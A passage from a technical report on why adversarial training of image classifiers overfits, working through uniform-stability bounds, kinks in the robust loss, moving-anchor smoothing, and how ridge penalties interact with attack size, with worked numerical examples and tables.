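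This guarantee has limits that matter for robust overfitting. It concerns only the gap between training and test loss, so even an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same weights has κ = 0. It also applies more naturally to losses than to accuracy. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that κ can only be 0 or 1 for a classifier scored as right or wrong, because changing one training example either never flips an answer or flips at least one. They avoid this with a loss that rises gradually as an answer nears the decision boundary.

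### Gradient descent on convex losses

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) applied uniform stability to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one randomly chosen example at a time. They imagined two runs, one on S and one on S′, that start from the same weights and pick examples in the same order, and tracked the distance between the two runs' weights.

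The argument needs three properties of the loss. It must be convex, meaning that it never dips below any of its tangents. It must be smooth, so that its gradient changes no faster than B times the distance moved. And its slope must never exceed some number L. At each step there is a chance of 1 − 1/n that both runs use the same example. For a smooth convex loss and a learning rate of at most 2/B, such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. With chance 1/n they use the example that differs, and the distance can grow by up to 2αL. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per step. Multiplying the total by the slope L gives

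κ ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates over the whole run.

Strong convexity changes the result. A loss is λ-strongly convex if, for any weights u and v,

ℓ(u) ≥ ℓ(v) + ∇ℓ(v)·(u − v) + (λ/2)‖u − v‖²

so it rises above each tangent at least as fast as a bowl of curvature λ. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss is enough to guarantee this. A step on the same example now pulls the two runs together, multiplying their distance by at most 1 − αλ. The differing example still pushes them apart, by an average of up to 2αL/n per step, but the pull strengthens with distance and the push does not. The two balance at a distance of 2L/(λn), which gives

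κ ≤ 2L²/(λn)

This bound does not depend on the number of training steps. Hardt and colleagues prove it for a smooth loss with a constant learning rate of at most 1/B, where each step also returns the weights to a fixed bounded region if they leave it. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) derives matching bounds for gradient descent that uses the whole training set at each step.

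For illustration, let L = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Without strong convexity, the bound is 0.2 after one epoch of single-example steps and 40 after 200 epochs, which is useless for a loss that is usually below 3. With λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.004 after any number of epochs. The two bounds are equal when αT = 1/λ, here after 1,000 steps. Early stopping has the same relation between time and penalty, so the unpenalised run is about as stable as the penalised one until early stopping would have ended it.

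A growing upper bound doesn't prove that the gap grows, but Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, found that the linear growth does occur for at least one convex loss, which is linear in the weights. With this loss, every use of the differing example pushes the runs apart by the same amount and nothing pulls them back. Chen, Jin and Yu also proved that, over the whole class of smooth convex losses, an algorithm that minimises the training loss faster must be less stable in the worst case.

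Practical training adds momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Hardt and colleagues suspected that this might speed up training but worsen generalisation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) shows that, for smooth convex losses, momentum weakens the generalisation guarantee by at most a constant factor of order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), where m is the share carried over. At the common setting m = 0.9 this factor is about 32, so the guarantee is much weaker but still holds.

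Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which Hardt and colleagues could only bound κ by a quantity that grows as a power of the number of steps. Their bound also requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/t, much faster than in Rice and colleagues' runs, which held the rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs. A penalty would restore the stronger guarantee if λ exceeded B, the sharpest curvature of the loss. In the least-squares example B is 1, and a penalty above 1 would make the model fit less than half of the strong direction. Practitioners usually use far weaker weight decay in deep networks.

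### The exact minimiser

The argument about two runs required smoothness, but an older result by Bousquet and Elisseeff does not. They studied the exact minimiser of a penalised training loss and ignored how an algorithm might find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the idea with a picture of a valley. If the floor is nearly flat, changing one training example can shift the lowest point a long way, whereas curvature limits how far it moves.

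Let F(w) be the average of ℓ(w; zᵢ) over the training set S plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where ℓ is convex with slope at most L. Let F′ be the same objective for S′, which has z′ in place of one example z. Call the two minimisers w and w′, and the distance between them d. The proof needs only one consequence of strong convexity, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes: at distance d from its minimum, the objective is higher by at least (λ/2)d². Applied to both objectives, this gives

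F(w′) − F(w) ≥ (λ/2)d²
F′(w) − F′(w′) ≥ (λ/2)d²

Add the two lines. The penalties and all the shared examples cancel on the left, which leaves

(1/n)·[ℓ(w′; z) − ℓ(w; z) + ℓ(w; z′) − ℓ(w′; z′)] ≥ λd²

Each of the two differences in loss is at most Ld, so 2Ld/n ≥ λd², and therefore

d ≤ 2L/(λn)

The loss on any example then changes by at most 2L²/(λn), the same bound as for gradient descent on a smooth, strongly convex loss. The proof does not require smoothness, so the loss may have kinks where the gradient jumps.

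Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded that an algorithm that simply minimises its training error cannot be stable in their sense. A stable algorithm has to accept a significant number of training errors, though they should not exceed the level of noise in the data. A penalty too weak to leave any training errors is therefore probably too weak for the guarantee to be useful.

The result for the minimiser does not automatically apply to the steps that lead to it. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* that gradient descent can be inherently less stable when the loss has kinks. Two runs on either side of a kink can take very different steps even on the same example, and the distance between them can grow with the square root of the number of steps, however large the training set is. Adversarial training can introduce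 such kinks even when the original loss is smooth, because it maximises the loss over possible attacks, as Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) stress in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*.

With a strongly convex objective, though, further training can fix this. If each run ends within ρ of its own minimiser, the two sets of weights differ by at most 2ρ + 2L/(λn). A learning rate that shrinks on a suitable schedule brings ρ towards zero, even if the objective has kinks, so a longer run has a better stability guarantee than a short one.

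## What does the adversary change in the theory?

The previous section's guarantee for unlimited training covers gradient descent on a loss that is strongly convex and smooth. An adversary preserves convexity, because the maximum of convex functions is convex, but it can destroy smoothness by adding kinks where the gradient jumps.

### Where the kinks come from

Consider a model with one weight w and one input x, and a loss of −wx, which falls as the score wx rises. An attacker who can change x by up to ε wants the score to be as low as possible. If w is positive, the best attack lowers x by ε. If w is negative, the best attack raises x by ε. The robust loss is therefore

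−wx + ε|w|

For any fixed perturbation, the loss is linear in w and therefore smooth. The robust loss is the maximum of these lines, so it has a corner at w = 0, where the attacker switches from one perturbation to the other.

With x = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the slope is −0.04 to the left of the corner and +0.02 to the right. Suppose the two runs of the stability argument, whose training sets differ in one example, are a negligible distance apart on either side of the corner. If each takes a step with a learning rate of 0.01, the left run moves right by 0.0004 and the right run moves left by 0.0002, so they finish 0.0006 apart. On a smooth loss, two runs that close together would have taken practically the same step.

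With one weight, the separation can't build up, because both runs move back towards the corner. In this example, they coincide again after the next step. A model with many weights can have many corners facing different directions, and the separations they cause can add up.

In 2022, Xiao and colleagues bounded the size of these jumps. They assumed that the ordinary loss is smooth in the weights, with constant B, and that changing the image changes the gradient by at most L_z times the size of the change. The robust loss h then satisfies

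‖∇h(w) − ∇h(v)‖ ≤ B‖w − v‖ + η, with η = 2·L_z·ε

for any two sets of weights w and v. The gradient of the robust loss at w is the ordinary gradient at the worst image for w, and the same holds for v. Changing the weights from w to v on a fixed image alters the gradient by at most B‖w − v‖. Swapping one worst image for the other alters it by at most L_z times the distance between them, which is at most 2ε because both lie within ε of the original. In the one-weight example L_z is 1, and the jump of 0.06 is exactly 2 × 1 × 0.03.

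### Growth with training time

Kinks add one term to the previous section's stability bound for convex losses. A step on a shared example, which could not separate the two runs on a smooth loss, can now move them apart by up to αη, where α is the learning rate. With L again the steepest slope of the loss and n the number of examples, the bound for learning rates of at most 1/B becomes

κ ≤ L(η + 2L/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

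The 2L/n term shrinks as the dataset grows, because each run samples the differing example less often, but the η term does not shrink, because kinks in the loss can separate the runs at every step. The bound therefore keeps growing with training time even with unlimited data. It grows fastest while the learning rate is high, which conflicts with the learning-rate experiments discussed later.

A tighter bound is available for long runs. For convex losses with kinks and a fixed learning rate, Bassily and colleagues' bound is L²α√T + L²αT/n, apart from constant factors. It grows with √T instead of T if the dataset is large. With L = 1 and η = 0.06, it becomes the smaller of the two after roughly 280 steps. Xiao and colleagues object that it does not depend on ε, so it stays large even when ε shrinks to zero. The objection is fair for small ε, but it does not make linear growth the better description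 of a long run.

They also built an example in which the runs do separate. Its loss is η times the largest amount by which any of T coordinates exceeds its small threshold, or zero if none does. In one run, the differing example pushes every coordinate over its threshold, and each later step pushes a different coordinate back down. This run moves by about αη in each of T perpendicular directions, a total distance of αη√T by Pythagoras's theorem, while the other run never moves. The construction needs at least as many weights as steps, which deep networks have, since 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 take only about 78,000 steps. However, the loss is artificial, and the result concerns the distance between two sets of weights, so it doesn't prove that robust accuracy must fall.

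The growing bound implies a best time to stop. Training also has to get close to the minimum, and a standard bound on how far it falls short is D²/(αT) + L²α, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Adding this to the bound on the gap and minimising over T gives

T* = D / (α · √(Lη + 2L²/n))

For L = L_z = D = 1, ε = 0.03, n = 50,000 and α = 0.01, the best stopping time is about 15,800 steps without an attacker and about 410 with one. Doubling the dataset would raise the first figure to about 22,400 steps but add less than one step to the second. These figures come from upper bounds, so they show how the theory behaves and are not recommendations for a real run.

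Xiao and colleagues tested the dependence on ε by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and values of ε from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger ε. This agrees with the bound, but many other explanations of robust overfitting would also imply that a stronger attack does more harm.

### What strong convexity restores

If the robust loss is λ-strongly convex, each step on a shared example still pulls the two runs together, but the pull now has to offset the kinks as well as the differing example. The effects balance when the runs are (η + 2L/n)/λ apart, so

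κ ≤ Lη/λ + 2L²/(λn)

This bound does not contain T. As before, adding weight decay to a convex loss is enough to obtain it if the weights stay in a bounded region. The table gives the bounds for the same values as before, with λ = 0.1 in the last two columns.

| Steps | Convex, no attack | Convex, ε = 0.03 | Strongly convex, no attack | Strongly convex, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.6 | 0.0004 | 0.6 |
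| 10,000 | 0.004 | 6 | 0.0004 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 60 | 0.0004 | 0.6 |

With a batch size of 128, 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 are about 256 epochs, a realistic length for a long run. A bound of 60 is useless for a loss that rarely exceeds 3. The bound of 0.6 is also loose, but it would still be 0.6 after a million steps.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear under strong convexity. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that the gap can never exceed a fixed limit. The test loss could still rise late in training as long as the gap stays within that limit.

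The limit depends on λ. The paper's CIFAR-10 runs used weight decay of 0.0005. Even if a deep network's robust loss were convex, the bound at that strength would be 120 with the numbers above. Reducing it to 0.05 would take a λ of about 1.2, which is too strong for the least-squares model in the previous section to fit well. The adversary therefore increases the regularisation that the guarantee needs, but too much regularisation still makes the model fit poorly.

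### Why a term in ε remains

The exact minimiser of a strongly convex robust loss is much more stable than this bound suggests. The previous section's bound for the minimiser, 2L²/(λn), does not assume smoothness, so it still holds and gives 0.0004 in the table's setting. The remaining 0.6 in this bound comes from the path gradient descent takes.

In the one-weight model, if the average input is less than ε away from zero, the penalised robust loss has its minimum exactly at the corner, w = 0. Replacing one example in a large dataset will usually leave the minimum there. But with a fixed learning rate, the runs on the original and modified datasets both keep jumping over the corner instead of settling there, and they can easily be on opposite sides when training stops.

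Shrinking the learning rate removes this effect, but only slowly. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues use a standard result for strongly convex losses with kinks in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024). If the learning rate at step t is proportional to 1/t, the distance to the minimiser falls in proportion to 1/√t. For that distance to be as small as the minimiser's own instability, training on n examples needs on the order of n² steps. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.5 billion single-example steps, or 50,000 epochs, far longer than any practical run.

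### Smoothing the loss with a moving anchor

The 2024 paper's main contribution is an algorithm that removes the effect of the kinks without moving the minimum. It pulls the weights towards an anchor that moves with them, rather than towards zero as weight decay does.

1. Keep two copies of the network's weights, the working weights w and the anchor u.
2. Hold the anchor still and train the working weights for N steps on the robust loss plus (p/2)‖w − u‖².
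3. Move the anchor part of the way towards the working weights, u ← τu + (1 − τ)w, where τ is between 0 and 1.
4. Return to step 2, starting from the current working weights.

At a minimum of the original loss, w and u can be equal, which makes the extra penalty zero. The algorithm therefore has the same global minima as unpenalised training.

Step 2 is a strongly convex problem if the robust loss is convex, so its exact solution moves by at most 2L/(pn) when one training example changes. Step 3 is a step of gradient descent on a different function of the anchor, called the Moreau envelope:

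M(u) = min_w [R(w) + (p/2)‖w − u‖²]

where R is the average robust loss on the training set. This function is smooth even where R has kinks. For R(w) = ε|w|, for example, it replaces the tip of the V with a parabola between −ε/p and ε/p. The gradient of M at u is p(u − w), with w the solution of step 2, so moving the anchor towards w is the same as moving it downhill on M.

If step 2 ends within a distance ρ of its exact solution, the guarantee for convex losses is

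κ ≤ L(2L/n + 2pρ) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

where T counts moves of the anchor and α = (1 − τ)/p is the step size of each move. With accurate inner solutions, the term in ε has gone and the remainder is the usual bound for smooth convex losses. It still grows with T. The algorithm makes adversarial training about as stable as ordinary training, while a fixed penalty on a strongly convex problem would give a bound that does not grow at all.

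Xiao and colleagues checked the main prediction on a toy problem that satisfies the assumptions. The loss had kinks, and they drew between 10 and 100,000 examples from a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution. As the number of examples grew, the generalisation gap shrank to zero with the moving anchor but not with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

### Weakly convex losses

Deep networks do not have convex losses, but the moving anchor requires only weak convexity. A function is ℓ-weakly convex if adding (ℓ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex, which means that it never curves downwards by more than ℓ. The cosine function, for example, is 1-weakly convex. Any smooth loss is weakly convex, and taking a maximum over perturbations preserves this property. The robust loss of a network with smooth activation functions can therefore have kinks and many separate minima and still be weakly convex.

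If p is larger than ℓ, step 2 is strongly convex again. Weight decay would again need an impractical strength, with λ above ℓ. With anchor steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t and sufficiently accurate inner solutions, Xiao and colleagues prove a bound of order

L²T^q / (n · min(ℓ, p − ℓ))

for some q between 0 and 1. This again has no term in ε and shrinks with more data, but it grows with T. They describe the algorithm as the first with a guarantee of uniform stability for weakly convex losses with kinks.

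An earlier paper, *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (2022), shows that if an algorithm's weights are stable, the slope of the Moreau envelope on the training data is close to its slope on the whole distribution. This guarantee suits non-convex problems, where training may only reach a point with a small slope, but it does not bound the robust loss on new images.

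### Does the anchor work, or the averaging?

The 2024 paper reports 200-epoch learning curves on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255. After about epoch 100, robust test accuracy fell with ordinary stochastic gradient descent but not with the moving anchor. The paper also reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without extra images labelled by another model.

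| Training loss | Extra data | Stochastic gradient descent | Moving anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | No | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.86 |
| Plain adversarial | Yes | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | No | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.32 |
| TRADES | Yes | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.31 |

The extra data add about 7.5 points in every case, and the gain from the anchor is almost the same with or without them. Xiao and colleagues see this as support for treating instability from kinks and a shortage of data as separate problems whose effects add up. The theory does not explain why the anchor helps TRADES so much more than the plain loss, since both involve a maximum over perturbations. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may account for part of the gain.

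In the experiments on the algorithm's settings, the fraction τ affected robust accuracy far more than p did. If p is zero, step 2 becomes ordinary adversarial training and step 3 becomes a running average of the weights, so the method reduces to weight averaging. Robust accuracy with TRADES was 63.17% at p = 0, and it ranged from 62.40% to 63.86%, with no clear trend, as p rose from 0.00001 to 100,000. With τ = 0, the anchor moves all the way to the working weights each time, and robust accuracy was 56.86%. It rose to 58.34% at τ = 0.5 and 63.17% at τ = 0.995.

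The averaging therefore seems to account for nearly all of the benefit, while the penalty the proof depends on made no measurable difference. The results for large p are also puzzling, because at p = 100,000 a plain gradient step at any learning rate in the paper's main schedule would overshoot the anchor and diverge. The experiment may not have applied the penalty in the form the theory describes.

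Stability theory offers an explanation for why averaging helps. In their 2022 paper, Xiao and colleagues proved that averaging the weights over a whole run halves the convex bound. If the distance between two runs grows steadily, their averaged weights are about half as far apart as their final weights. The halved bound still grows with T, so this result cannot explain a learning curve that stays flat. Averaging also cancels jumps back and forth across a kink, as in the one-weight example, but according to the 2024 paper, plain weight averaging has no proof of uniform stability for losses with kinks.

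A rival explanation is that averaging finds flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) describes this as a common justification for averaging in adversarial training, but notes that researchers rarely test such justifications in isolation. It also cites work that finds averaging equivalent to lowering the learning rate. That equivalence fits the kink account too, since smaller steps produce smaller jumps.

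### How much applies to a deep network?

The first obstacle is that the analysis assumes a single L, B and L_z that hold for all weights and images. Networks with the popular ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, have kinks even without an attack. Even for smooth networks, nobody knows L_z well enough to calculate η, and a large L_z can turn a tiny perturbation budget into a large jump.

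*The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that uniform-convergence bounds, which must hold for a whole class of models at once, are often vacuous for very large networks. Stability bounds apply to a particular algorithm instead, but they can also be vacuous, like the bound of 60 above.

The 2022 bound for non-convex losses is even weaker. It assumes learning rates of at most 1/(Bt) and, for a large dataset, grows roughly as LηT/B. But each step moves the weights by at most the learning rate times L, so two runs under the same schedule can differ in loss by at most about 2L²(1 + ln T)/B. With L = 1 and η = 0.06, this trivial limit falls below the theorem's bound after just over 200 steps. For long runs, the theorem therefore provides no evidence that training time causes the decline.

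*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) nevertheless uses a version of this bound to compare training methods. Across its 229 models and seven datasets, adversarial training usually left a larger generalisation gap than training on random perturbations. The theory predicts the direction of that difference, but its bounds are too loose to predict the size.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) averages over possible datasets instead of taking the worst one. Its bound depends on how much gradients vary between examples and on how good the starting weights are, which suggests starting from a network that already has a low robust loss. For convex losses, however, these improvements affect only terms that shrink with n and leave the term ηLαT unchanged. The main results also cover only a single pass through the data, whereas robust overfitting appears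 after many passes.

A two-layer network is closer to practice than a general convex loss. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) makes no assumption about the data or the size of the perturbations. It bounds the distance between two runs by a quantity of order α√T + αT/n, plus a term for attacks that miss the worst perturbation. This bound grows at the same rate as the older one for convex losses with kinks, and smoothing with a Moreau envelope removes the α√T term. However, the network's width must exceed a constant times (αT)², which amounts to early stopping for a network of fixed size. If the constant is 1, training for T = 100,000 steps at a learning rate of α = 0.01 requires a million hidden units.

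*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the convex bound to several machines that train on separate data and share their weights. In a test on logistic regression, with ten machines holding ten examples each, the robust generalisation gap grew with both ε and training time. But the attack limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, and under such an attack the robust logistic loss has a kink only where all the weights are zero, so kinks can explain little of the growth. Ordinary overfitting is a more likely cause, because there were 200 features and only 100 examples.

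Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, criticise the earlier bounds for not vanishing as the dataset grows. They focus on how sharply the attack responds to the weights. Let q be the largest distance that the perturbed image can move per unit change in the weights, ignoring very small changes in the weights. For a strongly convex ordinary loss, summing their bound over an unlimited number of steps gives a maximum distance between two runs of

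4L / (n · (λ − 2·L_z·q))

provided that λ is greater than 2·L_z·q. This is a more demanding standard of adequate regularisation than the earlier result, which allowed any positive λ, but in return the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. If λ is too small, the bound grows exponentially with training time.

PGD scores badly on this measure because it uses only the sign of each gradient value. A tiny change in the weights can flip a sign and move the perturbation a full step in the opposite direction. When Tian and Mao replaced the sign with a smooth curve, the generalisation gap shrank as they made the curve gentler. The gentler attacks were also weaker, even on training images, and networks trained on them may not withstand ordinary PGD. The smaller gap could mean a less robust classifier, as in run C.

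## Is the adversary itself enough regularisation, or is a penalty needed too?

Attacks complicate stability theory by making the loss non-smooth, but they also penalise large weights, since changing a feature raises the loss more when the model weights that feature heavily. In linear models this implicit penalty has an exact formula. It works much like a ridge penalty with squared loss, but with logistic loss (cross-entropy for two labels) it affects which features the model uses without stopping the weights from growing.

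### An attack as a penalty on the weights

Take a classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, that predicts the sign of the score w·x. Its margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum with one term for each feature. As in the earlier one-weight example, the worst change to feature j costs ε|wⱼ|, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature separately. The worst-case margin is therefore

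y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If the budget limits the ℓ2 norm instead, the best attack pushes the input straight along w in the harmful direction and subtracts ε times the ordinary length of w. For any norm, the attacker subtracts ε‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ that a perturbation of size 1 can reach. The robust logistic loss on one example is

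log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖\*))

This is the exact maximum, so a linear classifier can train against the true worst case without PGD.

A small invented dataset shows what the extra term does. It has ten training examples and two features, and only the first feature is informative about the label. We multiply each example's features by its label, so that a positive score is always correct. Nine examples are then at (1, 0), and the tenth, an outlier, is at (0.2, 0.6). The attack uses the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.1.

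While the weights are small, the logistic loss is almost a straight line, so all ten examples count equally. The two features average 0.92 and 0.06. A unit of weight on the second, accidental feature would raise the average margin by 0.06 but let the attacker lower it by another 0.1, so adversarial training leaves that weight at exactly zero. Ordinary training would start using this feature at the first step. Statisticians use the ℓ1 norm as a penalty, in a method called the lasso, because it removes weak features altogether in this way.

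The protection does not last. As the first weight grows, the nine typical examples gain large margins and contribute little to the loss. The odd example's attacked margin is only a ninth of theirs, so it comes to dominate the loss. Once the first weight passes about 1.15, putting weight on the accidental feature lowers the total loss. The table shows the weights that minimise the robust loss plus a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². The last two columns give margins divided by the length of w. The new example is at (0.5, −0.4).

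| Penalty λ | Best weights | Second weight ÷ first | Smallest attacked margin in training | Attacked margin on the new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1.11, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | (3.62, 1.08) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | (6.01, 3.59) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.00001 | (11.2, 10.0) | 0.89 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Approaching 0 | unbounded, in direction (0.6, 0.8) | 1.33 | 0.46 | −0.16 |

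In every row, the classifier gets all ten training examples right under attack, so robust training accuracy stays at 100%. With λ = 0.00001, it still classifies the unaltered new example correctly, but an attacker can flip the answer. With almost no penalty, it relies more on the accident than on the real feature. Training without a penalty moves down the same table as the run gets longer, because early stopping acts like a penalty that weakens the later training stops.

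### Why the attack does not end the fitting

The logistic loss has no minimum on separable data without a penalty. This is still true under attack if some classifier gets every attacked training example right. Doubling that classifier's w doubles both y(w·x) and ε‖w‖\*, which lowers the loss, so the weights grow for as long as training continues.

The direction of the weights does settle, approaching the one with the largest worst-case margin on the hardest training example, which is (0.6, 0.8) in the example above. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) uses a bound on the remaining misalignment that is proportional to 1/log t after t steps. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This kind of harmful drift can therefore continue long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

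Under an ℓ2 attack, adversarial training run indefinitely converges to the same classifier as ordinary training, as long as the examples remain separable under attack. For weights of length 1, the attack subtracts the same ε from every margin, so the direction that maximises the smallest margin does not change.

Squared loss is another matter. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, write out the robust loss of linear regression under an ℓ2 attack. If rᵢ is the error on training example i, the attacker can increase its size by ε‖w‖, and the average loss becomes

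(1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖)² = (1/n) Σ rᵢ² + ε²‖w‖² + (2ε‖w‖/n) Σ |rᵢ|

The middle term is a ridge penalty with λ = ε², and the last term adds further shrinkage while errors remain. No model that uses its inputs can bring this loss to zero, even with more weights than examples, because ε²‖w‖² remains when every rᵢ is zero. The adversary therefore supplies a lasting penalty here, but its strength depends on the threat. The best ridge penalty depends on the noise and the amount of data, so there is no reason for ε² to be the right amount.

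### Overfitting without any noise

Donhauser and colleagues found that a penalty could improve robustness even on data without noise, although the usual reason for a penalty is to keep a model from fitting noise. Their inputs are isotropic Gaussian, so each feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the regression version, the correct answer is exactly w\*·x for a true weight vector w\* of length 1. They let the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio, which makes the test error predictable.

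They trained these regression models without an attack, since an ordinary ℓ2 attack would already prevent a perfect fit, and attacked them only at test time. The attacker may move an input by up to ε at right angles to w\*, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Let E be the squared distance between w and w\*, and P the squared length of the part of w at right angles to w\*. On clean data the average squared error is E. The attack adds ε√P to the size of every error, and averaging the square gives

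E + 2ε√(2EP/π) + ε²P

Only weight in the irrelevant directions counts towards P. A ridge penalty shrinks this weight faster than it damages the useful part, at least at first. The clean error counts the two kinds of mistake equally and is lowest with no penalty, but the robust error counts P more heavily and is lowest at some positive λ. With ε = 0.4, which Donhauser and colleagues use in their plots, their formula gives the following values.

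| Features per example | Clean error, no penalty | Robust error, no penalty | Best λ for robust error | Clean error at that λ | Robust error at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.766 | 0.2 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 1.019 | 3.5 | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.090 | 60 | 0.973 | 0.999 |

A model that always answers zero has an error of 1, whether or not it is attacked. With two features per example, the gain from the penalty is real but small, under 3%. With eight features the gain is larger, but the best penalty shrinks the model so much that it hardly beats always answering zero. This model is a regression counterpart of run C, the stable but useless classifier from the start of this report.

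Donhauser and colleagues' classification results bear more directly on adversarial training. The label is the sign of the first feature, the other features are irrelevant, and training uses the robust logistic loss under an ℓ∞ attack. In simulations with 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and ε = 0.1, both clean and robust test error rose substantially when they kept lowering the penalty weight λ after robust training accuracy had reached 100%. Gradient descent without a penalty showed the same pattern, producing its best classifier partway through 500,000 steps.

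An ordinary attack with ε = 0.1 can carry an input across the true boundary and might therefore add hidden noise. This happens for about 8% of the training examples, because that share of a normal distribution lies within 0.1 of zero. The researchers therefore repeated the training with attacks that could not change the first feature. The robust error was similar and still lowest at a positive λ. Their theorem gives exact limits for both kinds of attack when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and simulations at finite size followed the predicted curves.

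The formulas in that theorem are too complicated to reveal a cause, so the researchers conjecture an explanation and support it with simulations. With a strong penalty, training roughly maximises the average worst-case margin, which favours classifiers that use few features. With a weak one, it maximises the smallest margin, and the classifier has to spread weight over many irrelevant features to fit every awkward example. The invented table has the same pattern. From top to bottom, the smallest attacked margin rises from 0.10 to 0.46 while the average falls from 0.82 to 0.46.

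In 8,000 dimensions, spreading the weight across features makes a classifier much more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. If the weight vector has length 1, the clean score has a standard deviation of 1. An attack with ε = 0.1 can shift that score by up to 0.1 if all the weight is on one feature, but by up to 8.9 if the classifier spreads it evenly.

This account also explains why the unpenalised classifier's robust error fell when Donhauser and colleagues deliberately flipped a moderate share of the training labels. With enough wrong labels, no classifier can fit every example under attack, so the weights no longer move towards the harmful direction. A tuned ridge penalty still did better at every level of label noise.

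How much ridge helps depends on the attack. With ℓ2 attacks in the same classification task, even the best ridge penalty made almost no difference, and robust error stayed high. Under these attacks, the adversary and the penalty both act on the length of w, which doesn't affect a linear classifier's predictions.

Donhauser and colleagues also looked for robust overfitting in a small neural network with one hidden layer. They trained it to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, after discarding every image that other networks had taken more than 100 epochs to fit. Robust accuracy still fell between the best checkpoint and the last. Mislabelled or ambiguous images are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of robust overfitting, although results from an easy two-digit task are weak evidence of how much such images contribute on CIFAR-10.

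### How strong a penalty?

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, relate the penalty strength λ to the attack size ε. Kernel regression fits a smooth, possibly curved function f, and a ridge penalty λ‖f‖² keeps f from becoming too complicated. They study what happens as ε and λ shrink together when the attack is bounded in ℓ2 norm.

If λ is much smaller than ε², the fitted function passes through every training point and is almost flat there, so a small perturbation hardly changes its value. The function must then be steeper between the training points, which makes it more sensitive to perturbations of new inputs, since these fall there. For example, if two neighbouring training points have the values −1 and 1, a cubic curve that is flat at both points is one and a half times as steep midway between them as a straight line would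 be.

For two nearby points on a line, Zhang and Li prove a ranking:

- Adversarial training does best with λ of the same order as ε², and then beats ordinary regression without a penalty.
- With a much larger λ, it performs about as well as that ordinary regression.
- With a much smaller λ, including zero, it does worse than ordinary regression.

The ranking holds for both the error on clean inputs and the function's steepest slope, which is used as a proxy for robustness. The theorem does not cover the error under attack. For more general kernels and larger datasets, the paper proves only that too small a penalty makes the function steeper than ordinary regression does.

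One experiment tested long training on 50 artificial examples with three features, with results averaged over 50 repeats. Without a penalty, the clean test error of adversarial training fell from 0.238 after 10 steps to 0.136 after 1,000, then rose to 0.151 after 30,000. The steepest slope was also lowest after 1,000 steps and ended 24% above that minimum.

Zhang and Li's experiments on handwritten digits fit the theory less well. They replaced the attack with random noise, which has nearly the same limit in the theory. For the digits 2 and 7, the test error was 0.162 with a negligible penalty and 0.160 with the best one, against 0.215 for ordinary regression. Too little penalty did almost no harm, and they suspect numerical problems are the reason. The rule that λ should be of order ε² is thus a useful guide to how the two relate in a smooth, idealised problem, but it doesn't give a weight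 decay value for a deep network.

### Wide networks and the fading effect of the attack

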